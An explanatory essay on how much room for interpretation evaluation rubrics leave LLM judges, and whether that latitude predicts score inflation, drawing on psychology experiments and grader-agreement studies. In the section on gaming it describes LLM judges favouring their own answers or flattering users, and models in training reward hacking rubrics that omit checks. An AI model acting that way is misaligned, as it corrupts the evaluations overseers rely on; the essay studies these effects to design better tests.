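# How much room for interpretation an evaluation rubric leaves, and whether that predicts gaming

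## What does it mean for a rubric to leave room for interpretation?

A rubric is a written grading standard that lists criteria, usually with score levels or weights. Some rubrics also include a reference answer, which is an official correct answer that the grader sees next to the question. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use them too, because much of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a computer program can check. Developers use rubrics for both testing and training, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. In training, a model produces an answer, a grader scores it against the rubric, and the training process adjusts the model to favour answers that score well.

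The grader is usually another language model, called an LLM judge. A human or model grader has to decide whether an answer meets a criterion, and rubrics seldom settle every case. Interpretive latitude is the range of scores a grader could give the same answer while still following the rubric, and it is wider for loose rubrics than for tight ones.

The psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed in *Elastic Justification* (1996) that people misuse this kind of room: a factor they know they should ignore sways them more when the factors they should consider are uncertain. If the same is true of LLM judges, or of the companies that run them, vague wording invites inflated scores and better wording should help, though neither claim is obvious.

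### How an LLM judge produces a score

The simplest format is a comparison, in which the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one, with or without a rubric. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) treats the version without a rubric as the baseline and lists a rubric among the additions that can improve it.

Alternatively, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt template, in which the judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The template doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7, or specify whether accuracy counts for more than clarity. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on single-number ratings without a reference answer, using 5,000 prompts. The ratings varied between runs and clustered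 near the top of the scale.

In the format that matters most here, the judge marks each criterion separately, usually as met or not met, and software uses a formula to turn the marks into a score. The judge no longer has to decide how good an answer is overall.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small worked example. Someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A, which is fifteen words long, suggests walking or taking the bus and adds that walking is free while the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B makes a single short recommendation; suppose it reads "Take the number 9 bus. It gets there in ten minutes." The rubric has four criteria, and the paper gives two sets of weights for them.

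| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. Under weighting 1, A gets 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and B gets 0.30.

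Many rubrics also include penalties, and the same marks from a judge can produce different scores depending on how penalties are counted. Suppose we add a criterion worth −0.25 for giving false information, and B's bus claim is false. One convention subtracts the penalty and divides by the sum of the positive weights, so B scores (0.30 − 0.25) / 1.00 = 0.05. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), instead gives credit for each penalty an answer avoids and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. B didn't avoid the penalty, so it scores 0.30 / 1.25 = 0.24.

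HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, applies this method on a large scale, and much of the later evidence uses it. It contains 5,000 medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer should not do (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The judge, which is GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's setup, takes one criterion at a time and returns a yes or no with an explanation. Software then adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the positive points available. A bad enough answer can score below zero on a single conversation, but the average over all conversations is limited to between 0 and 1.

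In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reprint the instructions given to the HealthBench judge, which include rules meant only to remove room for interpretation. An answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, but if the criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", other examples also count. For instance, an answer that warns of stomach trouble such as cramps passes a criterion that lists nausea, vomiting and constipation as examples. Without that rule, two careful graders could easily disagree. Flathers and colleagues also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cite HealthBench in the documents that accompany their models, which gives each company a stake in the results.

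### Where the room comes from

The campus rubric leaves less room for interpretation than most. Small changes to it reveal five sources of latitude, though one counts as latitude only in a loose sense.

A rubric can leave room for interpretation by using vague words, which have a single meaning but no exact boundary. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "tall", which everyone understands even though no particular height makes a person tall. The campus rubric would have the same problem if "uses at most 12 words" were replaced with "is brief". A grader could defend either mark for fifteen words, and under weighting 2 that decision moves answer A from 0.30 to 0.65.

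An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, and the grader has to choose one. "Travel cost" could mean only money, or it could include time, in which case B's ten minutes arguably meet the criterion. The rubric's writer can remove the ambiguity with a definition, such as "mentions the fare". Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that definitions help much less with vagueness, because a borderline case remains borderline however carefully someone defines the term. Even with "mentions the fare", it is unclear whether an answer that calls the bus "cheap" meets the criterion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also give a real example, a rubric OpenAI has proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. It relies on terms like "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which different political traditions understand differently.

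Pan and colleagues built their example to show that a rubric can leave the winner undecided even when every word is clear and every mark is certain. If the rubric lists the four criteria but gives no weights, a judge can use weighting 1, under which A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, weighting 2, which reverses the result, or anything in between. A judge that names a winner has therefore supplied its own trade-off rule, and it may not say so. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, 400 such conflicts without a trade-off rule, it left its own rule unstated in 29.8% of them. An agreed set of weights resolves this, provided somebody has the authority to set it.

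Some criteria depend on facts the grader cannot check, and rewording them does not solve the problem. If the rubric adds the criterion "travel times are correct", a judge with no timetable has to guess whether B's ten minutes is right. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer tend to over-credit wrong answers, so these guesses tend to err toward leniency. A reference answer helps, but judges that rely on it alone give low scores to correct answers that it omits.

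The last source is whatever the rubric leaves out. If the number 9 bus goes to the airport, answer B is useless. But under the original four criteria with weighting 2, B still beats A by 0.70 to 0.30, because it selects one option and uses at most 12 words. Every mark in the table is correct, and any other grader would give the same marks.

An omission is a different kind of failure, because by the definition above the rubric leaves no room for interpretation here. Only one score is compatible with following it, but a model can be wrong about anything the rubric never mentions without losing points. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly distinguish cases where the grader credits a criterion that stronger graders reject from cases where strong graders apply the rubric and still favour answers that they would rate worse without it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric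 Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow older terms from educational testing: a rubric is reliable if its scores are reproducible, and has content validity if its criteria cover what they ought to cover. Vague words make a rubric less reliable, whereas omissions reduce its validity and can't be detected by testing whether graders agree.

Omissions seem to be very common. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five language models look for flaws in the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark of 525 conversations. In 89.1% of the conversations, a majority of the models judged that the rubric lacked a criterion implied by the user's request. This figure is uncertain because the models agreed poorly about which rubrics had which flaws, and no physician checked their verdicts. But the true figure is unlikely to be low, since nobody can list everything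 that might be wrong with a medical answer.

Chen and colleagues go further and cite a mathematical proof that, for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some goal with which the resulting scores are uncorrelated. The proof shows only that no single rubric can serve every purpose, so a given rubric may still serve its own purpose well.

### From disagreement to gaming

Latitude in a rubric is enough to produce disagreement between graders, and that disagreement need not favour anyone. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners graded the same exam answer, which reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law. One gave it 1 because the reasoning lacked that section, another gave it 7 because they treated the section as implicit, and the third gave it 8. Nothing suggests that any of them wanted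 the candidate to pass or fail. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) covers 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians marked the same answer on the same HealthBench criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of them. Some of that disagreement will come from carelessness rather than latitude, but it looks random and has no obvious beneficiary.

Gaming means raising a score, to someone's benefit, without raising the quality that the score stands for. The grader, the graded model and the developer can each do it. An LLM judge may overrate its own answers or those of its model family (self-preference), or shift its grades towards what an author or user appears to want (sycophantic scoring). A model rewarded in training for high rubric scores may find ways to raise the reward while moving away from what it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer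 can choose the judge, the prompt or the scoring formula to get the result they want. As noted earlier, two respectable formulas gave the same misleading answer scores of 0.05 and 0.24.

Applied to AI evaluation, Hsee's proposal, elastic justification, predicts that a motive to raise a score shifts the score more when the rubric is loose than when it is tight. Testing this takes four measurements, the average scores from judges with and without the motive under each rubric. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges with no stake give an answer 6.0 on average under either rubric, while judges that wrote the answer themselves give it 6.3 under the tight rubric and 7.5 under the loose one. The motive adds 0.3 points under the tight rubric and 1.5 under the loose one. Elastic justification predicts that the effect will be larger under the loose rubric, as it is here by 1.2 points.

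Some similar patterns would not support it. If the self-grading judges added 1.5 points under both rubrics, they would be biased, but the bias would not depend on latitude. If every judge, with or without a stake, scored a point higher under the loose rubric, that rubric would produce higher scores regardless of motive. If scores under the loose rubric spread out around an unchanged average, the result would resemble that of the Thai examiners. A study that varies only the rubric or only the motive cannot distinguish between these explanations.

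A "motive" in Hsee's sense is a factor that a person wants to consider and knows to be improper. It is far from clear that an LLM judge wants anything, but the test does not depend on whether it does. A researcher only needs to find a factor that the rubric gives no grounds for counting and that shifts scores in a predictable direction, such as the judge having written the answer, and then measure how much it shifts scores under each rubric.

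Part of the prediction is true almost by definition, because a grader that follows a rubric allowing only one score cannot favour anyone. The empirical question is whether graders with a motive to favour someone do follow the rubric, since a grader willing to ignore it could inflate scores just as easily under tight wording. People, at least, seem to hold back. *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002) found that the vagueness of people's private information limited how far they shaded their reports, even when the rewards for misreporting stayed the same.

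The proposal fits the grader best, and it fits developers to the extent that they have to defend their choices. It fits a model in training rather badly, because the model has no verdict to justify and responds only to reward. If the rubric that determines the reward doesn't check whether the bus goes to campus, tightening the wording of the other criteria will not stop the model from recommending the airport bus.

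## What did the research on people find?

Hsee first tested elastic justification on choices, in a 1995 paper, and then on judgments a year later. In the 1995 design, people chose between two options. One was better on the factor that should have decided the choice, while the other was worse on that factor but was attractive for an irrelevant reason. People chose the second option more often when Hsee made the deciding factor uncertain than when it was certain.

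A hypothetical example shows why that is odd. Suppose a company tells an employee to book whichever hotel is nearer to her meeting. Hotel A is a 10-minute walk away, and hotel B is a 15-minute walk away but has a pool, so she has to book A. Now suppose the map gives ranges instead, 5 to 15 minutes for A and 10 to 20 for B. The midpoints are the same, so someone who cared only about the walk would still book A. But B could now turn out to be nearer, and an employee who wants a swim can tell herself that it probably will.

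Hsee's 1996 paper is closer to grading, because participants made judgments instead of picking an option. He found the same pattern in two studies in different contexts, and he called the ambiguity that allows it "elasticity". He suggested that people are justifying their judgments to themselves, which would mean that they need an excuse even when nobody is checking.

Schweitzer and Hsee took this further in 2002 with four experiments on reporting private information. Suppose someone selling a flat has to tell a buyer how long the commute takes. If she knows it takes 30 to 40 minutes, she might say 30. If she knows only that it takes 20 to 50, she might say 20. Participants took the width of the range into account, whereas pure opportunists would ignore it and report whatever benefited them most, given the risk of being caught. How justifiable a report seemed to participants statistically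 accounted for the link between elasticity and reporting. This last result is weaker than the others, because people who have just stretched an estimate have a reason to call it justifiable.

### Excuses as a formal model

The economist Sarah Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, gives a related idea a mathematical form. A person has a true preference, and also a set M of preferences that they think a good and reasonable person might hold. Faced with a menu of options A, the person keeps every option that comes top under at least one preference in M, and then picks their own favourite among those:

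choice from A = the person's favourite within M(A), where M(A) contains the top option in A under each preference in M.

The model can be applied to grading by treating the options as scores and M as the set of defensible readings of a rubric. Suppose three readings of a loose rubric would give an answer 5, 6 and 7. A grader who wants the answer to do well gives it 7, and a grader who wants it to fail gives it 5. If a tight rubric allows only the reading that gives 6, both graders give 6. In this model, the gap between a friendly and a hostile grader equals the rubric's interpretive latitude. This is a stronger claim than Hsee's prediction that the gap grows with latitude, and real graders may well choose less extreme scores.

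Ridout built the model to explain a group of experiments, several of which are well controlled for this kind of research. In a 1979 study by Melvin Snyder and colleagues, people chose between two rooms showing films, and one of the rooms had a wheelchair user in it. When both rooms showed the same film, people didn't typically avoid the wheelchair user. When the films differed, people typically did avoid the wheelchair user, and they could give the film as their reason.

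Christine Exley's 2016 experiment tested risk as an excuse for not giving. Participants chose between money for themselves and money for a charity. They treated risk as a drawback when the donation was risky and their own payment certain, but as acceptable when their own payment was risky and the donation certain. A wish to keep the money explains both patterns, which no stable attitude to risk could produce.

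In an experiment by Emily Haisley and Roberto Weber (2010), participants could take a fairly equal split with a stranger, or a larger prize for themselves that left the stranger a lottery for small prizes. They chose the equal split when the lottery's odds were known and the selfish option when the odds were unknown. They preferred known odds when asked to choose between the two lotteries directly, so a liking for unknown odds doesn't explain the selfish choices. Participants who had just made that direct choice mostly stopped using the unknown odds as an excuse, seemingly because they found it hard to abandon a standard they had put on record.

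A 2016 study by Uri Gneezy and colleagues is the closest of these to grading. Participants picked the funniest joke from a set, and the jokes' writers could offer to pay them for choosing theirs. In a second experiment, participants advised someone else on an investment and could earn a bribe by recommending a particular asset. The bribes influenced both decisions, but only when participants saw them before evaluating the options, while the money could still affect how funny a joke seemed.

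Ridout chose these experiments because they fit the model, so they are not a survey of the field. She notes that they all concern morality or fairness, and that she knew of no experiments on other kinds of excuses, such as appeals to prudence. Applying the findings to a grader deciding whether an essay is "well organised" therefore requires some extrapolation.

Inferring motives from choices also requires assumptions. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) considers someone who makes the same kind of choices as the people in the film study. Under an earlier, looser model of rationalisation, these choices show only which film the person prefers, and even someone who would rather sit with the disabled person, all else being equal, could make them. The paper gets stronger conclusions by requiring each justification to be a consistent ranking of all the options. Similarly, an evaluator can't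 tell from a suspicious-looking set of scores alone what the grader was trying to do.

### Choosing not to know

In all of these experiments the researchers supplied the excuse. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang showed in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007) that people will also preserve an uncertainty they could easily remove. In the basic version, participants could take $6 and give a stranger $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In the other version, participants saw only their own payoffs. They could reveal the stranger's for free by clicking a button, but many didn't. Among those whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the basic version, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

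This result has held up well. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined experiments using versions of this design in a meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice*. About 40% of participants avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid it than when everyone received it. Some participants may have avoided it because they didn't bother to click, not because they wanted an excuse, but Vu and colleagues also found evidence consistent with excuse-seeking.

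### Bending the standard

A grader with a loose rubric can also change what the standard means. In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (1989), David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg asked students to compare themselves with their peers. The students rated themselves more favourably on traits that cover many kinds of behaviour, such as sophistication, than on narrow ones, such as punctuality. A student who reads a lot can take sophistication to mean reading, and one who dresses well can take it to mean clothes. When the researchers narrowed the criteria students could use, the self-ratings became less favourable. Of the classic experiments, this one comes closest to tightening a rubric for a grader who is marking their own work.

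People can also change how much weight they give a criterion without changing what it means. Ridout describes a 2004 study by Michael Norton and colleagues in which participants chose between a man and a woman for a traditionally male job. When the man had more education and the woman more experience, participants tended to choose the man and cite education. When the researchers swapped the qualifications, participants still tended to choose the man, but cited experience. Each decision had a respectable reason behind it, so only someone who could compare the two versions would have seen the bias.

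Money has a similar effect on ideas of fairness. In an experiment by Ismael Rodriguez-Lara and Luis Moreno-Garrido (2012), which Ridout also discusses, participants answered test questions at a randomly assigned wage per correct answer, and then one member of each pair divided the pair's earnings. Among participants with many correct answers, those with a high wage tended to divide the money by earnings, while those with a low wage tended to divide it by correct answers alone. Participants with few correct answers and a low wage tended to favour an equal split. Because wages were assigned at random, it is hard to attribute the high scorers' different principles to upbringing or outlook.

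Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005) is the best-known study of this kind. Evaluators chose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. They gave more importance to qualities that favoured the man, though they didn't see him as tougher or better educated than an identically described woman. The campus example has the same gap, because a rubric with no weights lets the grader decide the winner. In a further experiment, evaluators committed to the importance of the criteria before learning the candidates' sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

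### Which findings have survived

The hiring result did not replicate. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues ran a large replication that combined materials from the police chief study with others from a 2007 paper by Uhlmann and Cohen. Uhlmann co-wrote the replication, so the failure can't be blamed on hostile replicators. In the original work, male evaluators who felt objective discriminated most against women. In the replication, male evaluators favoured women overall, especially when the researchers had made them feel objective. Female evaluators showed some of the original pattern, but this depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

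The reversal may have occurred because attitudes had changed in the fifteen years since the original studies, or because some participants guessed the purpose of the experiment and tried not to look sexist. Tierney and colleagues found some support for both explanations. They also found that participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to adjust the hiring criteria in favour of women, the opposite of the original result.

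I don't think this result alone counts as a success for the general idea. The criteria still shifted, but in the opposite direction, and a theory that explains favouritism towards men and towards women equally well doesn't predict which will occur.

A study would need to establish separately what each evaluator wants, and then check whether their criteria shift in that direction. One part of the replication came close to this. Male evaluators whose self-image had just been threatened became less likely to favour the woman, which suggests that some motive influenced them, though Tierney and colleagues call their own explanation highly speculative.

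The replication did not retest the experiment in which evaluators committed to the criteria first. Research on child care provides better evidence on commitment and is also relevant to whether motives are involved at all.

### Beliefs instead of motives

According to the main rival account, people fill gaps in the evidence with what they already believe, regardless of what they want. An employer who believes men make better police chiefs will favour the man when the applications are unclear, even if she would like to appoint a woman.

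A little arithmetic shows how closely this can imitate elastic justification. Suppose a grader's score is a weighted average of what the answer shows and what the grader expected:

score = w × evidence + (1 − w) × expectation

The weight w is high when the rubric makes the evidence clear and low when it doesn't. Suppose the evidence points to a 6, and a grader expects 7 from its own answers and 5 from other people's. With a tight rubric and w = 0.9, it gives 6.1 if it thinks the answer is its own and 5.9 if it doesn't. With a loose rubric and w = 0.5, it gives 6.5 and 5.5. The gap grows from 0.2 to 1.0 points, as elastic justification predicts, even though this grader has no motive to favor its own answers. It may even be right to score this way, if its own answers are better on average.

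To separate the two accounts, researchers need people whose beliefs and wishes conflict. Bastardi, Uhlmann and Ross (2011) studied prospective parents who believed that home care was better for children but intended to use day care. As Tierney and colleagues describe the experiment, these parents read about studies that used different methods and reached opposite conclusions. They rated whichever method favoured day care as the better one, in line with their wishes rather than their beliefs.

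Charles Ebersole repeated the experiment in 2019 with a much larger sample that included people who were already parents. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found the reverse of the original result. Participants' beliefs, rather than their wishes, predicted which method they preferred. Parents who had already made their child care decisions, and so had more to justify, were no more biased than people who were still planning. Tierney and colleagues registered this analysis only after Ebersole had collected the data, which makes it somewhat less conclusive than a study designed for the purpose.

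Ebersole also asked some participants which method they considered more valid before telling them what the studies had found. Among these participants, the effect of prior beliefs disappeared. Committing to a standard first can therefore work even when the bias comes from belief, so an evaluator can use it without settling the argument about motives.

*The ego is no fool*, by Burro and Castagnetti, offers further evidence against motives as an explanation. Participants took an IQ test and then received messages from another player. In some conditions, the messages were about how the participants had performed relative to others. Burro and Castagnetti did not find that flattering messages fooled participants more easily, although they should have if people believe what they want to believe.

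But the prior-belief account doesn't easily explain the money experiments. Exley's participants knew the odds, so they had no missing information to fill in with prior beliefs. In the joke experiment, the bribe carried the same information whether participants saw it before or after reading the jokes, yet it influenced their judgments only when they saw it before. On balance, motives seem to bias judgments when people can gain money and still feel fair. The evidence is much weaker when people are assessing facts or research methods. Support for elastic justification in Hsee's exact sense still seems to rest mainly on the experiments that he and Schweitzer ran.

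Two other processes can produce a similar pattern. *Uncertainty increases* reports six studies in which uncertainty made people rely more on their feelings. In several of them, the researchers merely put participants in an uncertain frame of mind, and this increased the influence of momentary feelings on their decisions and product evaluations. A tempting option usually feels good, so this could explain some of Hsee's results without excuses. Unlike the excuse explanation, it predicts that uncertainty about something irrelevant should have the same effect. In the hotel example, an employee who is unsure about tomorrow's weather should become more likely to book the hotel with the pool, even though she knows both walking times exactly.

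The other process can occur even when people have no stake in the outcome. People distort new information in favour of whichever option is already ahead, and *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences in studies* concludes that the effect is stable and robust. Researchers usually measure it by asking people which option they prefer while they are still deciding, which might itself change the decision. In an experiment with 223 participants, leaving those questions out made no significant difference to the final choices. A grader who likes an essay's opening paragraph might therefore judge the essay generously on every later criterion, whoever wrote the essay.

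### What this predicts for graders

These experiments suggest tests that do more than compare loose and tight rubrics. The table shows what each of the two main accounts predicts for a judge that may favour its own answers.

| Test | If a motive bends the scores | If prior beliefs fill the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen the rubric | Favouritism grows | Favouritism grows |
| Reveal who wrote the answer only after the judge has assessed it, but before it gives a score | Favouritism shrinks | Little change |
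| Give the judge good evidence that its own answers are usually worse | It still favours them | It marks them down |
| Have the judge fix the meaning and weight of each criterion before it sees any answers | Favouritism shrinks | Favouritism shrinks |

The second and third tests best distinguish between the accounts. The third is easier to run with a language model than it was with parents, because a researcher can write the evidence into the prompt. The fourth is the most useful in practice, but the hiring studies show that it works only if evaluators commit to their criteria before they know which ones would help their favourite. A rubric therefore doesn't count as a commitment if the developer wrote it after seeing how its own model answers the questions.

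Norton's study also implies that a researcher who reads a judge's explanations one at a time will miss a lot of bias, because each explanation can cite a legitimate criterion even when the judge chose it based on who wrote the answer. To detect this, the researcher has to swap the two answers' strengths, or the names attached to them, and see whether the judge's priorities swap too.

The last prediction concerns facts the judge cannot check. Schweitzer and Hsee used elasticity to cover uncertainty as well as vagueness, and researchers on criminal evidence use the word in a similar way. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* treats camera footage as having low elasticity and a witness's identification of a suspect as having high elasticity, because witnesses can be mistaken for many reasons. If Hsee is right, a judge that cannot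 check a claim should have as much room to favour its own answer as one working with a vague criterion. A judge with no timetable for the campus bus, for instance, could give its own answer the benefit of the doubt. A researcher could test this by keeping the wording fixed and giving the timetable to only half of the judges. If the judges with the timetable favour their own answers less, some of the bias that seems to come from the wording comes from a lack of information, and rewriting the criteria would not remove it.

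## How can a rubric's latitude be measured?

Interpretive latitude is the range of scores a rubric allows for an answer, and researchers have three main ways to estimate it. They can have several judges grade the same answer and measure the spread of their scores. They can ask each judge for every score it would accept as defensible. If only the weights of the criteria are uncertain, they can calculate the score under every permitted weighting. Depending on the method, estimates for the same rubric can range from almost no latitude to most of the scale.

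### Disagreement between judges

The simplest statistic is the percentage of answers to which two judges give the same mark. It misleads when nearly every answer deserves the same mark, because two judges who barely read the answers would still agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative alpha means judges' scores for the same answer differ more than randomly shuffled scores would.

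Suppose two judges mark ten answers as meeting or not meeting a criterion, and they disagree about one, so observed disagreement is 0.10. Chance disagreement is the probability that two marks drawn at random from all 20 differ. If the judges agreed on five "met" and four "not met", there are 11 "met" marks and 9 "not met", and two random marks differ 52% of the time. Alpha is then 1 − 0.10/0.52, or about 0.81. If they agreed on nine "met" instead, observed disagreement is still 0.10, but there are 19 "met" marks and 1 "not met", so two random marks differ only 10% of the time and alpha is 0.

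In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge chatbot replies by answering yes-or-no questions, and checked whether each judge gave the same marks when the replies were in other languages. For replies to requests such as those for financial advice, Command-A's marks on whether the chatbot had refused to answer matched 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00 because there were almost no refusals to detect.

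The intraclass correlation, which researchers use for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

intraclass correlation = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between judges on the same answer)

If the variance between answers is 4 and the variance between judges is 1, the answers account for 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80 of the total variance. Some versions of this measure count it as disagreement when one judge is always a point harsher than the others, while other versions ignore constant differences.

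Neither statistic measures latitude directly, because both also depend on how much the answers vary. If the same judges grade very similar answers, with a variance of only 0.25 between the answers, the intraclass correlation falls to 0.25/1.25 = 0.20, even though the judges disagree as much as before. Alpha has the same problem. A study of latitude therefore also needs to report how many points separate the judges on a typical answer.

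### Noise and weak judges

LLM judges don't always give the same score when they rate the same answer again, so some disagreement between judges would remain even under a perfect rubric. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, each judge rated the same answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most common score. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured the same kind of inconsistency across several text-generation tasks.

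Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, separated this noise from the effect of wording. They gave 25 judges 880 items, and each judge saw an item four times, twice under one set of instructions and twice under a rewording that asked for the same thing. As a hypothetical example, if a judge agrees with itself on 97% of items when the wording stays the same and on 90% when it changes, the rewording has lowered its agreement by 7 points. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks in the study. The loss was largest, by a factor of about three, when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

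Coherence showed the largest loss, which is roughly what one would expect if loose criteria let irrelevant details sway a judge, since "coherent" is a vaguer standard than "factually correct", the standard in another task. This is weak evidence, though, because the tasks also used different texts and scales. Coherence was rated on a finer scale, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because it still showed the largest loss after the researchers collapsed the ratings into two categories.

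The subtraction is also unreliable for very noisy judges. A judge that often contradicts itself already has low agreement, so rewording appears to reduce it very little. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results from any judge that agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on a task.

Judges can also differ because some are bad at grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the Thai bar-exam study, examiners can give any half-point score from 0 to 10, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 exam answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks to answers with the right conclusion, even when its own comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. The official regulation requires graders to assess the reasoning, so those marks don't reflect a defensible reading of the regulation.

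### When the rubric is the cause

The same study provides the best evidence so far of disagreement caused by the rubric itself. Three examiners and a panel of LLM judges graded the same 15 answers to three questions, and every grader had the question, the official answer and the grading regulation. Under the regulation, graders check whether the conclusion is right and then place the reasoning in one of five categories. For an answer with the right conclusion, unusable reasoning earns 0 to 1 points, acceptable reasoning 5 to 6, and good reasoning 7 to 8.

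The regulation doesn't cover an answer that reaches the right conclusion through sensible reasoning but never cites the decisive section of the law. Three of the five answers to question 2 were like this, including the one described earlier that received scores of 1, 7 and 8. The strict examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners and for three leading LLM judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

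| Answers | Three examiners | Three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Question 2 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| Question 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |

Without the three disputed answers, the examiners' alpha rises from 0.36 to 0.73. The examiners all accepted that the conclusions in those answers were right, but differed over how much the missing citation mattered. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the strict examiner treated the missing citation the same way every time. Question 2 doesn't seem to have been especially hard either. Students averaged 4.45 out of 10 on it, against 3.86 and 3.73 on the others, although these averages are only a rough guide because a different examiner marked each question.

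In other settings, graders can disagree because the question itself is hard. Two doctors may disagree about whether an answer recommends the right dose because the medical evidence is unclear, and no rewording of the criterion would resolve that. The Thai study is unusual because the official answer settled the law and left only the grading in doubt.

The column for the LLM judges is more worrying. They gave the most disputed answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, so a researcher who had used only these judges would have concluded that the regulation was fairly clear. Adding more judges didn't help much: of 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 points on the three disputed answers and three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner, and even it gave one of the three answers 5.5. A developer who tightened a rubric by discarding the criteria on which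 LLM judges disagree could easily have kept this criterion.

Much of the LLM judges' agreement persisted without the regulation. When the researchers removed the regulation from the prompt and left only the official answer as a guide, the three leading judges still reached an alpha of 0.57, higher than the examiners reached when they had the regulation. The official answer explains part of this agreement, since removing it instead of the regulation lowered alpha to 0.47. Similar training may explain some of the rest, though the study didn't test this.

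These numbers are rough. With only 15 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and a different trio of examiners might have included no strict reader, or two. The study still shows that disagreement among LLM judges can badly understate a rubric's latitude, because the judges can share a reading that the rubric doesn't require. They can also share a bias, and if they all overrate long answers, for example, their scores will agree but be wrong.

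### Asking for every defensible score

The second method is to ask graders directly about latitude. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines rating indeterminacy as cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. Most studies use forced choice, where raters must pick a single option. Raters can instead select every option that could reasonably apply, and the paper calls these selections a response set.

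Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic, answering only "yes" or "no". Half think only "no" is reasonable, 20% think only "yes" is, and 30% think either is. If that 30% splits evenly, the result is 35% "yes" and 65% "no". A group in which 35% think only "yes" is reasonable and 65% think only "no" is would produce the same figures. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal which answers each rater considers reasonable unless the instructions say what to do when several are. One solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable.

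This affects which judge a developer chooses. Developers usually validate an LLM judge by checking how often its ratings match human ones. If people tend to answer "no" when they consider both answers reasonable, and a judge tends to answer "yes" in the same cases, the judge will look inaccurate even though it accepts the same answers as they do. Another judge may match the human ratings better only because it resolves doubtful cases the same way, which is little use to a moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation with forced choices could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than one selected using response sets.

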